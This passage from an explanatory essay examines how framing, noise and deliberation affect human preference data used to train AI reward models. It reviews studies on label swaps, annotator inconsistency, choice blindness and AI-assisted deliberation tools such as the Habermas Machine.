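Greater consistency helps the learner find the right order when there is no frame, but with the frame it doubles the fitted gap in the wrong direction. More data has a similar effect. At scale 1, A would win a majority of 11 choices by luck 31 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 choices only 7 per cent of the time. Extra answers average out the noise but not the frame's effect, which is present in every answer.

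This depends on how the frame works. The table assumes that the briefing changes how much people value A, so the larger scale multiplies its effect too. Xing's model instead includes a fixed pull on the answer, such as a habit of choosing whichever response comes first. Paying more attention increases the effect of the real difference but leaves the pull unchanged. If the 0.8 were such a pull, doubling the scale would raise the real difference to 1.0, and people would choose A 55 per cent of the time instead of 43. Careful thought may therefore overcome a habit but strengthen a view based on a one-sided briefing.

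The learner can't detect bias in people's choices from how well Bradley-Terry scores fit them. Xing shows that if a bias gives each option a fixed bonus or penalty, the scores can fit the choices perfectly and still rank the options wrongly. The learner also can't distinguish a misleading frame from useful information, such as a true report that an option costs more than people thought.

A frame worth 0.8 can reverse only pairs whose true gap is smaller than that, so most of the errors it causes are in close comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that reward models are especially sensitive to such errors. Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons. The models learned almost nothing when the closest 30 per cent of pairs were swapped, but could still learn much of what they otherwise would have when the clearest 30 per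 cent were swapped. Errors can also be hard to detect, since swapping a random 10 per cent of pairs reduced accuracy on a standard test by only 0.9 percentage points.

Some errors in real ratings may be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. These results could partly reflect a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, a developer who keeps only consistent annotators may be selecting for extreme views instead of careful thought.

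Wording seemed to matter too. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But no annotator rated an identical PluriHarms prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference was noise.

### What a learner should record

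Developers can't untangle noise, information and framing if they keep only the final choice. They would need at least four kinds of record.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Answers before and after deliberation | Who changed their mind, and on what |
| The briefing, speakers, options and question wording | Whether answers depend on the material |
| Each person's reasons | Whether a fact, a value or a misunderstanding lay behind the change |
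| Answers to the same questions some weeks later | How much of the change was noise or faded quickly |

Recording the material is most useful if different people see different versions. Suppose half of the participants read a briefing that lowers A by 0.8 and the other half read one that raises it by 0.8. At scale 1, A would win 43 per cent of choices in the first half and 79 per cent in the second. Together, that is 61 per cent, close to the 62 per cent expected without a frame. Real briefings will rarely cancel out this closely, but the gap between the halves would at least show developers that the ranking depends on what people read.

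Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could start by repeating a few items. They also recommend rewording some questions, randomising the order of responses and asking several questions about the same value. Asking annotators to rank three or more responses would help when they want different things from one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs can't identify the separate groups of preferences behind them.

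The reasons people give for their choices are less reliable than they seem. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. They did not report 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. That would stop them from fitting their reasons to the response on the screen, though they could still take their criteria from a briefing.

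Developers could also record how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Such records might help developers find the choices most worth presenting again, although agreement between annotators is different from one annotator giving the same answer twice.

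### When the later answer is better evidence

A later answer should get more weight than an earlier one if the person has corrected a mistake. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator scored some images again after six months. The scores were reasonably consistent, but the annotator lowered several of them after noticing errors in the images, such as a person using a cane inappropriately. A system that averaged the old and new scores would correct only half of each scoring mistake.

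A change in priorities is harder to interpret. Many of the more stable participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may just have got tired. The choices look the same either way, but a learner should follow the later answers if the participants had worked out what mattered, and probably not if they were tired.

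*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an outcome partly by whether the person still supports it later, by the preferences they hold then. This would catch choices that people come to regret. But if an AI system or a briefing has shaped those later preferences, people may approve of the outcome because of that influence. Their approval would be more convincing if people who had seen different material also approved.

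If Ruth changes her answer because she has learned an accurate and relevant fact, and gives the same answer a month later, a system learning from her has good reason to prefer the new one. Stability alone isn't a good enough reason, since she could remember a one-sided argument just as well. If her values have changed, or if her answer depends on which briefing she read, developers should keep both answers and note the circumstances in which she gave each. They could also show her the two answers and ask which she stands by.

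Whether a system should learn from quick or considered answers also depends on its purpose. A system that predicts which reply Ruth will click on tomorrow may do better with her quick answers, because she won't deliberate before clicking. There is more reason to use her considered answers in a system that advises her town about the empty plot.

### Systems that collect preferences through discussion or reflection

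Several AI systems already ask people to discuss or reflect. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, drafts statements from a group's written opinions, predicts which ones members will endorse, and revises them in response to members' criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards. These results measure approval and agreement, not whether people would give the same answers later. Groups may also have become less divided because everyone read the same AI-written statements and adopted their framing.

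In moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, a chatbot interviews people about the values behind their judgments. Other participants then say whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The method therefore records which changes people consider improvements, which ordinary ratings do not. The main results concerned whether participants felt well represented and thought the outcome fair, which does not show how stable their judgments were.

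Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a personal reward model from each person's conversation with a chatbot. In the larger of two studies, 21 people explained whether an agent picking apples in a simple simulated world was behaving respectfully. The chatbot guessed which features they were using to decide and suggested others. The models matched people's later labels with 68 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective conversation. In the second study, with nine people and dilemmas for self-driving cars, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

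The reflective model's better predictions are not evidence that reflection made people's views more stable. Participants labelled the test cases after talking with the chatbot, and at least five of the 21 had reconsidered their definition of respect because of its suggestions. Unlike the comparison model, the reflective model had a record of those suggestions, so it may have predicted better partly because the chatbot had helped to supply people's criteria. Blair and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the same cases again, or test whether different suggestions would have led to different definitions.

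*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that most AI tools for democracy are meant to infer preferences, not transform them. It proposes "AI reflectors" that would help people deliberate internally, but says the idea needs much more testing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one with 1,173 Americans. Participants received a short primer on a policy and recorded their positions on a seven-point scale. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their assumptions and the other side's reasoning. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three.

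| Activity before the discussion | Changed position during the activity | Average total movement by the end of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 points |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.76 points |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 points |

The video gave people no reason to change their minds about the policy, so the 17.4 per cent is a useful estimate of how many would have changed their answers anyway. That is more than half the figure for the chatbot. A developer who treated every change after the conversation as a considered revision would be training the system partly on noise.

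Li and colleagues argue that the similar totals are evidence that the chatbot did not steer people. The average direction of change was also similar in all three groups, which supports their argument. But everyone had read the same primer, so its framing could have influenced all three groups equally. The last survey came straight after the discussion, so the experiment did not measure whether the chatbot made people's positions more stable.
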